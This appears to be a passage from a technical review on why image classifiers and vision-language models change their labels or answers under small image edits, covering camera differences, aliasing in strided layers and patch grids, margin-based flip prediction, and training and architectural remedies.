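Phones differ in their lenses and sensors, in how they turn sensor readings into a picture, and in how they compress it. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues measured the combined effect of these differences on a classifier's labels, then tried to separate the causes. They showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed each picture from five angles with each of five mounted phones. One classifier, MobileNetV2, labelled all the photographs, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

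Accuracy was similar on every phone, at 59% to 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the label was right on at least one phone and wrong on another. Labels could also differ between photographs from the same phone: a Galaxy S10 that nobody had touched took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, and one was labeled "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

For the follow-up tests, Cidon and colleagues used unprocessed sensor files from the iPhone and the Samsung phone and changed one processing step at a time.

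| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy (%) | Right in one version, wrong in another (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 54.0 to 54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9 to 55.2 | 9.66 |
| Conversion software | ImageMagick, Adobe Photoshop | 54.75 and 49.96 | 14.11 |

Accuracy can hide changes to individual labels. In the JPEG row, it rose slightly as compression became heavier, even though 7.6% of the photographs were labelled correctly at one quality and wrongly at another. The format test used each format's default settings, and the average WebP file was less than a fifth the size of the average JPEG, so the test compares different amounts of compression as well as different formats.

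The conversion test is the easiest to interpret because it compares only two versions of each photograph. Together, the two accuracies and the 14.11% imply that about 9.5% of photographs were labelled correctly only after conversion with ImageMagick, and 4.7% only after conversion with Photoshop. The true flip rate is higher because the study doesn't count changes between two wrong labels, and with accuracy near 50% there could be many. The other two rows count a photograph if any two of its versions disagree, so their figures would rise with more versions and aren't flip rates for a single edit.

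Cidon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between phones to image processing, but their evidence is mixed. When they converted unprocessed files from both phones with the same software, disagreement fell by only 11.5% of its previous level. Either the sensors and lenses caused most of the disagreement, or the phones had already partly processed the "unprocessed" files, which is the explanation they favour. Photographing a screen may also exaggerate differences between cameras.

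The phone's processor had very little effect on the label. Cidon and colleagues ran the same classifier on identical image files on five phones with different chips. Only 0.64% of the images were labelled correctly on one phone and incorrectly on another. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed exactly, and so did the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The decoded JPEG images had different MD5 hashes in the two groups, so the classifier had received slightly different pixels. With PNG files, which decode to the same pixels everywhere, all five phones agreed. Anyone who wants to reproduce a label should therefore use the same JPEG decoder as well as the same classifier.

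### Neighbouring video frames

Nearby video frames differ naturally in small ways, and motion, focus, lighting and compression can all change at once. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) compared one frame from each of 3,139 videos with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way.

Four trained reviewers checked the pairs and rejected any in which the object or camera had moved a lot, the background or blur had changed noticeably, or a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. About 81% of the pairs passed.

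A video counted as correct only if the classifier labelled every accepted frame correctly. On one dataset, ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet scored 67.5% on the chosen frames alone and 52.5% on this stricter test. On the other, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 43.8%. In each dataset, therefore, at least 22% of the videos whose chosen frame was labelled correctly had a neighbouring frame with a wrong label.

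Further training on video frames raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the loss. On the first dataset the loss stayed at about 15 points, and on the second it fell from 13.2 to 9.4.

These are worst-case results over about 20 frames. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which Shankar and colleagues cite, found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, without having people check that the frames looked alike. The human check in the later study reduced one network's losses by 1.8 and 1.1 points, so visibly different frames can't explain most of the gap between the two studies. The worst-case scoring probably explains much more of it.

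Labels must also change more often than the accuracy figures imply. The video datasets use broader classes than ImageNet, so a network can switch between two kinds of the same animal and still be scored as correct, even though a key made from the ImageNet label would change.

### Answer changes in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show some of the same weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of edit to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. On the set that depends more on the pictures, the mildest glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 points. The strongest darkening changed the pictures far more visibly but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

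Glass blur was also the most damaging edit for Liu and colleagues' zero-shot classifier on ImageNet, but on Food101 frost and defocus blur reduced its accuracy more. The mildest glass blur did more harm than the medium or strong settings, which suggests that the strength scale for this blur may not match the damage it does. Saxena and colleagues suspect that rearranging nearby pixels disturbs a vision transformer's patches, while a change in brightness leaves the arrangement intact, but they didn't test this directly.

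In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026), Jung, Jeong and colleagues counted changed answers instead of measuring lost accuracy. They tested four models on M3CoT, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning about a picture. They gave each model the original picture and 15 copies with random changes in exposure.

| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Questions with at least one changed answer (%) |
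|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8 | 62.4 |

Each percentage is the share of questions for which at least one of the 15 copies changed the answer, so the flip rate for a single edit may be lower. For GPT-5.5, that rate could be anywhere from 0.64%, if only one copy of each affected question changed the answer, to 9.6%, if all 15 did. For Gemma-3-12B, the range is 4.2% to 62.4%.

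The exposure changes were also larger than the paper's title suggests, ranging from 0.45 to 0.65 EV in either direction. One EV is a doubling of the light, so the brighter copies correspond to 37% to 57% more light. Jung and colleagues report colour differences computed from the pixels, but these can't replace asking people whether the pictures look the same.

Their larger test covers more kinds of edit, but they chose its cases differently. For each question, they drew random edits until they found one that changed the model's answer and one that didn't, and gave up after 15 draws without a change. The table, which leaves out rotation, gives the share of questions for which they found an edit that changed the answer.

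| Pictures | Edit | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions | Exposure, 0.45 to 0.65 EV | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Physics questions | White balance | 44.3 | 60.6 |
| Physics questions | JPEG twice, quality 85–95 then 72–85 | 43.6 | 66.4 |
| Robot scenes | Exposure, 0.45 to 0.65 EV | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| Robot scenes | Smudged lens | 15.4 | 27.0 |
| Robot scenes | Motion blur | 16.8 | 33.0 |
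| Medical images | Contrast and mid-tone brightness | 58.3 | 51.0 |
| Medical images | Defocus blur | 44.3 | 38.5 |

The recompression result is striking because those JPEG settings are milder than any Liu and colleagues used. The type of question matters at least as much as the edit, since the same range of exposures changed answers more than twice as often for physics questions as for robot scenes. For the medical images, Jung and colleagues first removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the picture, which makes the test more relevant to vision but also raises the share of changed answers.

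A model can change its answer without a large change in what it detects in the picture. These models write out their reasoning before answering, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text for two exposures of a robot scene until it chose "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it ended with different answers. An ordinary classifier doesn't write out its reasoning, so these rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for image labels. The closed models may also give different answers on repeated runs with the same picture, which could account for some of their changes.

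GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions. Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of those, although it changed its answer on fewer than half of all questions.

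## Why labels change, and for which images

An edit changes the label when it shifts the class scores enough that a different class scores highest. Even a one-pixel shift can do this, because neural networks skip positions as they process an image. Training reduces the effect, but mainly for images that resemble the training photographs. The label is much more likely to change when the top two scores are close.

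### Pooling, stride and aliasing

Shifting an image only rearranges a filter's responses, so their total over the whole image (global pooling) stays the same, as Azulay and Weiss note, even for images unlike those in the training set. This still holds after a ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero, because the ReLU treats every position alike.

The argument fails for layers with a stride of 2 or more, which compute responses only at every second position or less often. Suppose a filter responds with 1 when a cat's eye is exactly at its centre and with 0 otherwise. With a stride of 2, the total response is 1 if the eye is at an even position and 0 if it is at an odd one, so a one-pixel shift can remove the eye from the network's features.

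Strides in successive layers multiply. ResNet-50 reduces 224 positions to 7 in each direction, a factor of 32, so the argument covers only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 1,024. For InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss give a factor of 60, or one shift in 3,600. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that, as expected, the accuracy of VGG-family networks with global pooling peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling stride and dipped in between.

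Skipping positions is harmless if the responses vary smoothly enough. By the sampling theorem, samples taken every s positions determine the whole signal if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Roughly speaking, no part of the pattern may repeat more often than once every 2s positions. The missing responses can then be filled in from the samples at positions xᵢ with a fixed interpolation curve B:

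r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Adding this up over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the same for every sample. A shift doesn't change the left side, so it can't change the total of the samples either. Azulay and Weiss call such responses "shiftable". If the responses contain finer detail than this, the total depends on where the samples fall, which is aliasing.

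Blurring before sampling removes fine detail, but the next ReLU can bring it back. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single spike and a copy shifted by one position. They blur both with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every second value.

| Step | Spike at position 4 | Total | Spike at position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
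| Sampled | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with bias 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

Without the blur, sampling would keep positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the totals would be 0 and 1. With it, both totals are 8, because sampling keeps either the first, third and fifth of the blur's weights (1 + 6 + 1) or the second and fourth (4 + 4). The individual values still differ, though, and the ReLU's output depends on the size of each one. In this example it keeps values above 5 and sets the rest to zero, so the totals become 0 and 6. An ordinary ReLU would subtract the 5 first and leave 1 instead of 6, but the totals would still differ.

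A perfect blur wouldn't solve the problem. It would turn the original spike into a single sample of 1, and the shifted spike into two samples of about 0.64 with small negative and positive values around them. Both sets of samples add up to 1, but a threshold between 0.64 and 1 would keep the first spike and delete the second.

Two experiments by Azulay and Weiss support this explanation. In the first, they trained classifiers on the features from different depths of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels from early layers, and the share grew with depth as the number of strides and ReLUs increased. In the second, they trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was about as accurate as the ordinary version, at around 80%, and shifts didn't change its labels, even for image sizes it wasn't trained on. This is good evidence that subsampling is the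 cause, at least in a small network.

A network could learn to blur before a stride, but only in layers whose filters are large enough. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for layers in ResNets that can't. ResNets have skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, and some of these connections subsample with 1-by-1-pixel filters. A filter that small multiplies every frequency by the same number, so it can't remove the high ones. The first layer's 7-by-7 filters are large enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that varied training images alone can't prevent aliasing. They also expect aliasing to matter for noise and compression, which change an image's fine detail without moving anything.

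Realistic shifts also move some content out of the frame and bring new content in, and no sampling rule can remove the effect of that change. Shifman and Weiss tested a network designed to ignore cyclic shifts, and realistic shifts of up to nine pixels still changed 3.4% of its labels, a little under half of ResNet-50's rate.

### Patches and positions in vision transformers

A vision transformer uses the same weights to convert every patch of an image into a vector. Michaeli and Soudry point out that this is a convolution whose stride equals the patch width, usually 16 pixels. ResNet-50 reduces the image's resolution over several layers, whereas a vision transformer does most or all of the reduction in one step. A blur strong enough to prevent aliasing in that step would erase much of the image's detail.

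Suppose a black pole two pixels wide occupies the last two columns of a patch. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, half of the pole moves into the next patch. The network then receives two vectors that each describe a one-pixel line at the edge of a patch, instead of one vector that describes a two-pixel line.

A shift of exactly 16 pixels avoids this, since the contents of each patch move intact into the next. It can still change the label, because the transformer adds a vector for each patch's absolute position, and the same contents now get a different vector.

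*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) names the same two causes and finds that a common scheme based on relative positions isn't shift-equivariant either. It treats the normalisation layers, which rescale each patch's vector, as harmless. Michaeli and Soudry disagree, probably because they also require equivariance for shifts smaller than a patch. Rescaling each vector separately is harmless when a shift only moves the vectors to new positions, but not when it also changes their contents.

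*Grid2Matrix* (2026) measured how the patch grid affects what a network represents. It gave a vision encoder 512-pixel pictures of grids and tested how well simple classifiers could recover the cells from the encoder's output. Cells inside a single 16-pixel patch were easier to recover than cells that crossed a patch boundary. Finer grids were generally harder, but neighbouring grid sizes could give quite different results because of this boundary effect.

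Ercan moved the patch grid over an unchanged photograph. With patches of P by P pixels, the grid has P² possible positions. Averaging DINOv2's predictions over four of them raised its score for labelling each pixel of a scene from 43.8 to 45.2. Part of that gain may come from averaging alone, which often improves predictions. Neither study counted changed image labels, so it is unclear how many the patch grid causes.

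### Photographers' habits and the limits of training

Labels can still change after standard training, even though its random crops make a network as likely to be trained on a photograph as on a copy of it shifted by one pixel. The training objective only rewards correct answers on the training images, so a network can satisfy it by being invariant only on those images and others like them.

This shortcut works on ImageNet because its photographs are framed in similar ways. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. They found similar biases in the position and size of objects across the other classes. A network trained on such pictures has few examples of small, off-centre terriers to learn from.

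To test whether this matters, they measured how typical each of 1,000 validation images was by averaging the similarity between its ResNet-50 embedding and the ten closest embeddings from the training images. Then they shifted a crop of each image by one pixel. The flip rate was close to zero for the most typical images and close to 30% for the least typical. Three different networks gave similar results. The test used the same kind of crop as the training, so an unfamiliar black frame can't explain the difference.

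Atypical images may also flip because many show a distant animal among several other objects, so more than one label is defensible and the margin is probably small. Azulay and Weiss found that low confidence also predicts flips, though apparently less well than low typicality.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that training matters. One ResNet-50 was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, another on images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and a third on enlarged and cropped images. The extra variety mostly reduced label changes for images edited in the same way as the training images. The networks hadn't learned a general rule that position doesn't matter.

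Augmentation, or training on edited copies, may not make a network respond identically even to two versions of a training image. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) suggests that a network may treat a photograph and its mirror image as two separate examples of one class. If it gives "tabby" a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.70 for the other, both answers are correct, but the second has a much smaller margin over the other labels.

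### How far scores can move before the label flips

Let k be the label, m the margin in logits, and δⱼ the amount by which an edit changes the logit of class j. The lead of k over any rival j after the edit is

(lₖ + δₖ) − (lⱼ + δⱼ) ≥ m − |δₖ| − |δⱼ|.

The label can't change if every logit moves by less than m/2, where m is the margin between the two highest logits. Suppose the logits are 6 for "tabby", 4 for "tiger cat" and 1 for "lynx", so the margin is 2. If no logit moves by more than 0.9, "tabby" can fall only to 5.1 and "tiger cat" can rise only to 4.9, so "tabby" stays on top. If the logits can move by 1, the two classes can tie at 5.

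The invented cat photograph from the first section had a margin of 0.91, so its label could change only if some logit moved by at least 0.45. After the one-pixel shift, "tiger cat" led by 0.07. The gap had changed by 0.98, so at least one of the two logits had moved by 0.49 or more.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a similar limit for the total movement of the logits. Let D be the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A flip requires |δₖ| + |δⱼ| ≥ m for some rival j. The sum of two numbers is never more than √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so a flip also requires

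m ≤ √2 · D.

With a margin of 2, no edit with D below 1.41 can change the label. This limit works better than the previous one when only one or two logits move a lot, and worse when hundreds each move a little.

A movement larger than either limit does not necessarily cause a flip. If darkening a photograph lowers every logit by 3, both limits allow a flip, but the order of the classes stays the same.

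Kalita and Singh also measured how much the logits moved under six mild edits: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. In convolutional networks, the size of the movement was almost unrelated to the margin (rank correlation −0.02). The edits moved the logits by similar amounts for confident and doubtful predictions, so labels flipped mostly on images with small margins.

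The risk of a label change falls quickly as the margin grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that only two classes matter and an edit changes the margin between them by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that the label changes is then 34% for a margin of 0.2, 16% for 0.5, 2.3% for 1 and about 1 in 30,000 for 2.

The size of the pixel change is a much poorer guide to whether a label will change. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that brightening changed the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression but flipped only 2.8% of labels, while compression flipped 21.7%. Compression probably did more damage than usual because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and the program enlarged them after editing.

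### Predicting which images will flip

The simplest way to find out whether an edit will change an image's label is to apply the edit and run the classifier again, but this takes a lot of computation for a large collection and many edits. The margin is already available from the original image, but using it requires choosing a threshold for how large is large enough.

Kalita and Singh set this threshold using a separate sample of images, which need no true labels. The method has four steps:

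1. Apply all the edits to each sample image and record √2 times the largest D.
2. Choose an acceptable risk, such as 5%.
3. Sort the recorded values and take the one below which about 95% of them lie. With 1,000 sample images, this is the 951st smallest.
4. For a new image, predict "no flip" if its margin is above that value.

If the new images come from the same source as the sample, at most 5% of them will both be accepted by this rule and change label under one of the edits. This limit held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's tests. On average, the rule accepted 23% of images, and about one in a thousand accepted images changed label.

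The guarantee is that at most 5% of all images will be accepted and then change label, which is weaker than a 5% limit among accepted images. On CIFAR-10, the rule accepted only 1.2% of images for convolutional networks, so the guarantee would have held even if all of them had changed label. On STL-10, which has larger photographs, the rule accepted 63.5% of images for vision transformers and was far more useful. The guarantee applies only to the edits used to set the threshold.

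Accounting for the particular edit can give a more precise prediction of whether the label will change. The gradient of the margin gives the rate at which the margin changes as each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. Multiplying each pixel's expected change by its gradient and adding these products to the original margin gives an estimate of the new margin. If the estimate is negative, the label should flip.

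For combined rotations and shifts, even the expected pixel changes are easy to get wrong. In one dimension, bilinear interpolation follows a straight line between neighbouring pixels. If a pixel has the value x₀ and its neighbours have x₋ and x₊, sampling t pixels to the right changes its value by

t · (x₊ − x₋)/2 + |t| · (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋)/2.

The second term has the same sign for movements to the left and to the right. For example, a pixel with value 200 between two pixels with value 100 drops to 190 when the image moves 0.1 pixels in either direction. If a rotation moves this point 0.1 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.1 pixels back, the two edits done together leave the pixel at 200, but adding their separate effects predicts 180.

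Bounja and Sakat (2026) corrected this mistake in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* and tested the correction on 256 ImageNet-style photographs with 64 edited copies each. The share of wrong predictions about flips fell from 11.97% to 10.23%. A method that measures the effect of small trial edits did slightly better, at 10.00%, but took more computation. Whether an error of 10% is good depends on how many labels flipped, because a rule that always predicts "no flip" would do better if fewer than 10% did.

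Different models also tend to be unstable on the same images, so a small model can help find doubtful images for a larger one. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence helps predict how other networks will respond to a one-pixel shift. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that questions with unstable answers in one vision-language model tend to have unstable answers in others. It then used the stability of smaller open models to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger closed model, would answer correctly.

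### Stability as a sign of correctness

If the labels of doubtful images change more often, a label that stays the same after editing should be more likely to be correct. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, used this idea to detect classification errors. They made five copies of each image: a mirror image, a horizontally blurred copy, a grey copy, one with more contrast and one with altered mid-tones. One version of their method measures how much the class probabilities change between the original and a single copy. The other gives the leading class scores for the original and all five copies to a small neural network, which is trained on known errors to detect new ones.

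Each method's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On STL-10, the classifier's confidence scored 0.807 and the change between the original and its mirror image scored 0.809. The grey copy was less informative, at 0.708, perhaps because removing colour also disturbs many correct predictions. The small network scored 0.813 with the original image alone and 0.846 with all the copies.

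The copies helped less on ImageNet. Bahat and colleagues report scores of 0.842 for confidence and 0.852 for the change in probabilities. The small network scored 0.866 with the original alone and 0.875 with the copies. Testing stability therefore accounts for less than a third of the network's advantage over confidence, and the rest came from learning to use the class scores.

Kalita and Singh got a much less favourable result for label stability, the share of their six edits that kept the label. Across four datasets, label stability scored 0.700 for convolutional networks, while confidence scored 0.876. Adding label stability to a model that already used confidence and the margin raised the model's score by only 0.001.

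The results disagree partly because the measures differ. With six edits, label stability can take only seven values, and most images get the highest. Bahat and Shakhnarovich used the full probabilities or scores, which also reflect changes too small to flip the label. Even so, stability can add information only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same scores respond differently to an edit. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated correct predictions from errors with a score of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

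Stability is more useful when the image itself makes the classifier overconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Kalita and Singh detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878 using a score based on a slight blur, compared with 0.753 using the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. But stability added almost nothing to a combined detector that was trained only on other kinds of damage and then tested on noise.

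#### Stable classifiers and accurate classifiers

The relationship is closer across whole classifiers. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* compared the accuracy of 150 ImageNet classifiers with their effective invariance, the score that combines label agreement with confidence. For rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°, the correlation between the two was 0.929 on the ordinary validation images and 0.928 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. For grey copies, it was 0.868 on the validation images and 0.940 on ImageNet-R.

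Effective invariance rewards confidence as well as stability, which probably explains part of this. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for more stable outputs and doesn't reward confidence. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.861 on the validation images but only −0.173 on ImageNet-R. For hard images, the classifier often assigns nearly equal probabilities to many classes both before and after an edit, so the divergence is small even if the classifier is mostly guessing.

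The paper also notes that networks built to ignore rotation may not follow the same trend. A correlation across classifiers doesn't show that any one classifier's stable labels are correct. Better networks may be more accurate and more stable but still repeat their remaining errors on every edited copy.

#### Errors that survive editing

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and its label survives a set of edits for 95% of the correctly labeled images and 70% of the others. That gives 760 stable correct labels and 140 stable wrong ones, so a stable label is correct 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the 80% for all labels. Of the 100 unstable labels, 60 are wrong. In this example, a label change is a useful warning of an error, but stability is only weak evidence that a label is correct.

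A second check would be most valuable for the most confident predictions, because confidence no longer separates right from wrong well among them. In Kalita and Singh's tests, about 600 predictions per run had a probability of at least 0.90, and around 15 of them were wrong. Label stability distinguished these errors from correct predictions no better than chance, with a score of 0.508.

Their tests on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, show that a classifier can keep its labels stable even when many of them are wrong. A ResNet-18 with a newly trained final layer labelled only 62.9% of the scans correctly but kept its label in 91.3% of comparisons. One of the six edits, the 2° rotation, left these tiny images unchanged. Even if every label change under the other five edits had fallen on a wrongly labelled scan, those scans would have kept their labels in 72% of comparisons under those five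 edits. Another ResNet-18, trained only on retinal scans, labelled 75.3% correctly and kept its label in 95.3% of comparisons.

Part of the reason was that drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, appeared in only 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The first network recognised just 12% of these test scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other labels. Adjusting the scores for the true class frequencies raised the average share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%, and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and stability.

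Kalita and Singh then deliberately produced the same kind of error by removing 98% of the training images for two CIFAR-10 classes and retraining the final layer of a ResNet-18. The model's accuracy on images from those classes fell from 77% to 9%, while label stability on the same images fell only from 87% to 82%.

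## Making predictions more stable

Developers can make a classifier's labels more stable by changing its training, its layers or the way they run it on each photograph. Extra training can help with compression and resizing, while most changes to the layers target shifts. Some networks never change their label under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but none of the methods below achieves this for realistic shifts.

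### Training on shifted copies

The usual remedy is augmentation, which trains the network on edited copies of images with their original labels and doesn't make the finished network slower to run. Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without random shifts. Training with shifts increased how often two shifted copies of a test image got the same label from 88.1% to 96.6%, and raised accuracy on unshifted images from 91.6% to 93.4%.

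Training on shifted images helps less with unfamiliar images. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on shifted CIFAR-10 images. Its consistency fell from 97.8% on the test set to 84.9% on the same images upside down. The network labelled only 45% of the upside-down images correctly, so small margins probably explain part of the drop. Still, the result agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding that augmentation mostly helps with images like those in training.

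### Stability training

Augmentation asks for the correct label on every edited copy. Stability training asks only that the network's output for the copy stay close to its output for the original. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, minimise

L = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where x is a training image, x′ is a copy with random noise added to every pixel, and f is the network's output. L₀ is the ordinary training loss, D measures the distance between two outputs, and α sets how much stability counts.

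In stability training, the ordinary loss uses only the clean image. Zheng and colleagues found that training on noisy copies in the usual way made the network worse at its main task. In their test, the network had to place a similar picture closer to a query image than a less similar one, and its score was the number of correct rankings minus the number of wrong ones. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300, and noise of 0.2 lowered it to 5,065. With stability training the score was 7,368, slightly higher than the 7,312 without noise.

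For embeddings, D is the straight-line distance. For classifiers, Zheng and colleagues use

D = −Σⱼ pⱼ(x) log pⱼ(x′),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. They call this the KL divergence, but the formula is the cross-entropy, which isn't zero when the two outputs match. If both copies get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.67. It reaches zero only if the network is also certain, so this version rewards confidence as well as stability.

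The main test was near-duplicate detection, which is close to what a perceptual hash does. Zheng and colleagues collected 650,000 images from Google Image Search and paired each with an edited copy. They also collected 900,000 pairs of different images, taking both images in each pair from the same search, so the images in many pairs were probably related. The program classified a pair as near-duplicates when the distance between the two embeddings was below a threshold.

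For copies saved at JPEG quality 50, stability training raised the share of pairs with a distance below 0.1 from 76% to 86%. The embeddings have length 1, so this distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995. With the threshold set so that 98% of reported matches were correct, the program found 3.0% more of the JPEG near-duplicates. For shrunken thumbnails, it found 1.0% more when 99.5% of reported matches were correct. The gains are modest because the original embeddings already worked well. They also show some transfer to other kinds of edit, since stability training altered images only with random noise.

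Labels became more accurate too, mainly under heavy compression. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.1% to 75.7% at JPEG quality 50 and from 61.1% to 67.9% at quality 10, while accuracy on the original images barely changed (77.8% and 77.9%). Zheng and colleagues don't report flip rates for these labels.

Each training step processes both the image and its noisy copy, which roughly doubles the forward-pass computation. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by training normally first and then applying the stability loss only to the final layers. They report that this worked as well as applying the loss to the whole network from the start.

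### Fine-tuning a network without labels

Liu and colleagues use a similar idea to adjust an existing embedding network, and their method needs no labels. If f is the original network and f′ the adjusted one, they minimise L₁ + λL₂, where

L₁ = −average of cos(f′(x), f′(T(x))),

L₂ = −average of cos(f(x), f′(x)).

T is a random edit from the chosen family. L₁ is low if the adjusted network gives an image and its edited copy similar embeddings. L₂ is low if the unedited image's embedding stays close to what it was before the adjustment, which keeps the network useful for its existing tasks.

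The experiment used a CLIP vision transformer and 20,000 ImageNet photographs, with JPEG compression as the only edit. Before fine-tuning, the average DivergenceRadius under compression was 0.084, and zero-shot accuracy on unedited photographs was 68.4%.

| λ | DivergenceRadius after fine-tuning | Accuracy on unedited photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99 |
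| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31 |

With λ = 0, nothing keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, so the network could minimise L₁ perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, like the program that labels everything "dog". Accuracy fell almost to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning can also move the image embeddings away from CLIP's text embeddings, which may explain part of the drop.

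At λ = 1, the radius fell by more than a quarter and accuracy fell by 0.4 points, which is a good trade for someone who mainly deals with recompressed images. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to blur or brightness changes, and the new flip rate can't be inferred directly from the smaller radius.

### Blurring before subsampling

Changes to the layers can reduce sensitivity to shifts without relying on the training images. One of the simplest is adding global pooling. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* tested three versions of VGG16 with global average pooling, and all three kept their ImageNet accuracy over a wider range of shifts than the ordinary network. But global pooling doesn't undo the aliasing in earlier layers.

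Zhang's remedy is to blur a layer's output just before the network discards some of it. Max pooling, for example, takes the largest value in each small window and usually moves the window two positions at a time. Zhang splits this into three steps:

1. Take the maximum in every window, without skipping any positions.
2. Blur the result with a small fixed filter.
3. Keep every second value.

Suppose the input is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the windows are two values wide. Ordinary max pooling gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-position shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur weighted 1, 2, 1, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. These are closer to each other and have the same total.

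The same method works for a convolution with a stride. The network computes the convolution and the ReLU at every position, then blurs and subsamples. Zhang left out the blur at the first strided convolution in ResNet because running that convolution at every position of a full-size image would take too much computation.

Using the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 raised ResNet-50's consistency on ImageNet from 89.2% to 91.3%, so about a fifth of the label changes disappeared. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by only 0.6 points. On ImageNet-P, the blur filter lowered the average flip probability from 7.9% to 6.9%. It lowered the rate for noise, blur and changes of scale as well as shifts, but raised it for brightness changes from 3.0% to 3.2%.

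Training alone is a poor way to find this blur. When Zhang let a CIFAR-10 network adjust its blur weights, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, probably because the training loss doesn't reward stability directly. The fixed blur also adds little computing time. In a small VGG network, the widest blur added 12.3% to the time per image.

Too much blur removes useful detail, and the ReLUs that follow it still leave the network somewhat sensitive to shifts.

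### Letting the content choose the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić avoid the problem with adaptive polyphase sampling. A layer that keeps every second value in both directions has four possible grids to keep, depending on where it starts. Ordinary networks always use the same one. Adaptive sampling keeps the grid whose values have the largest sum of squares.

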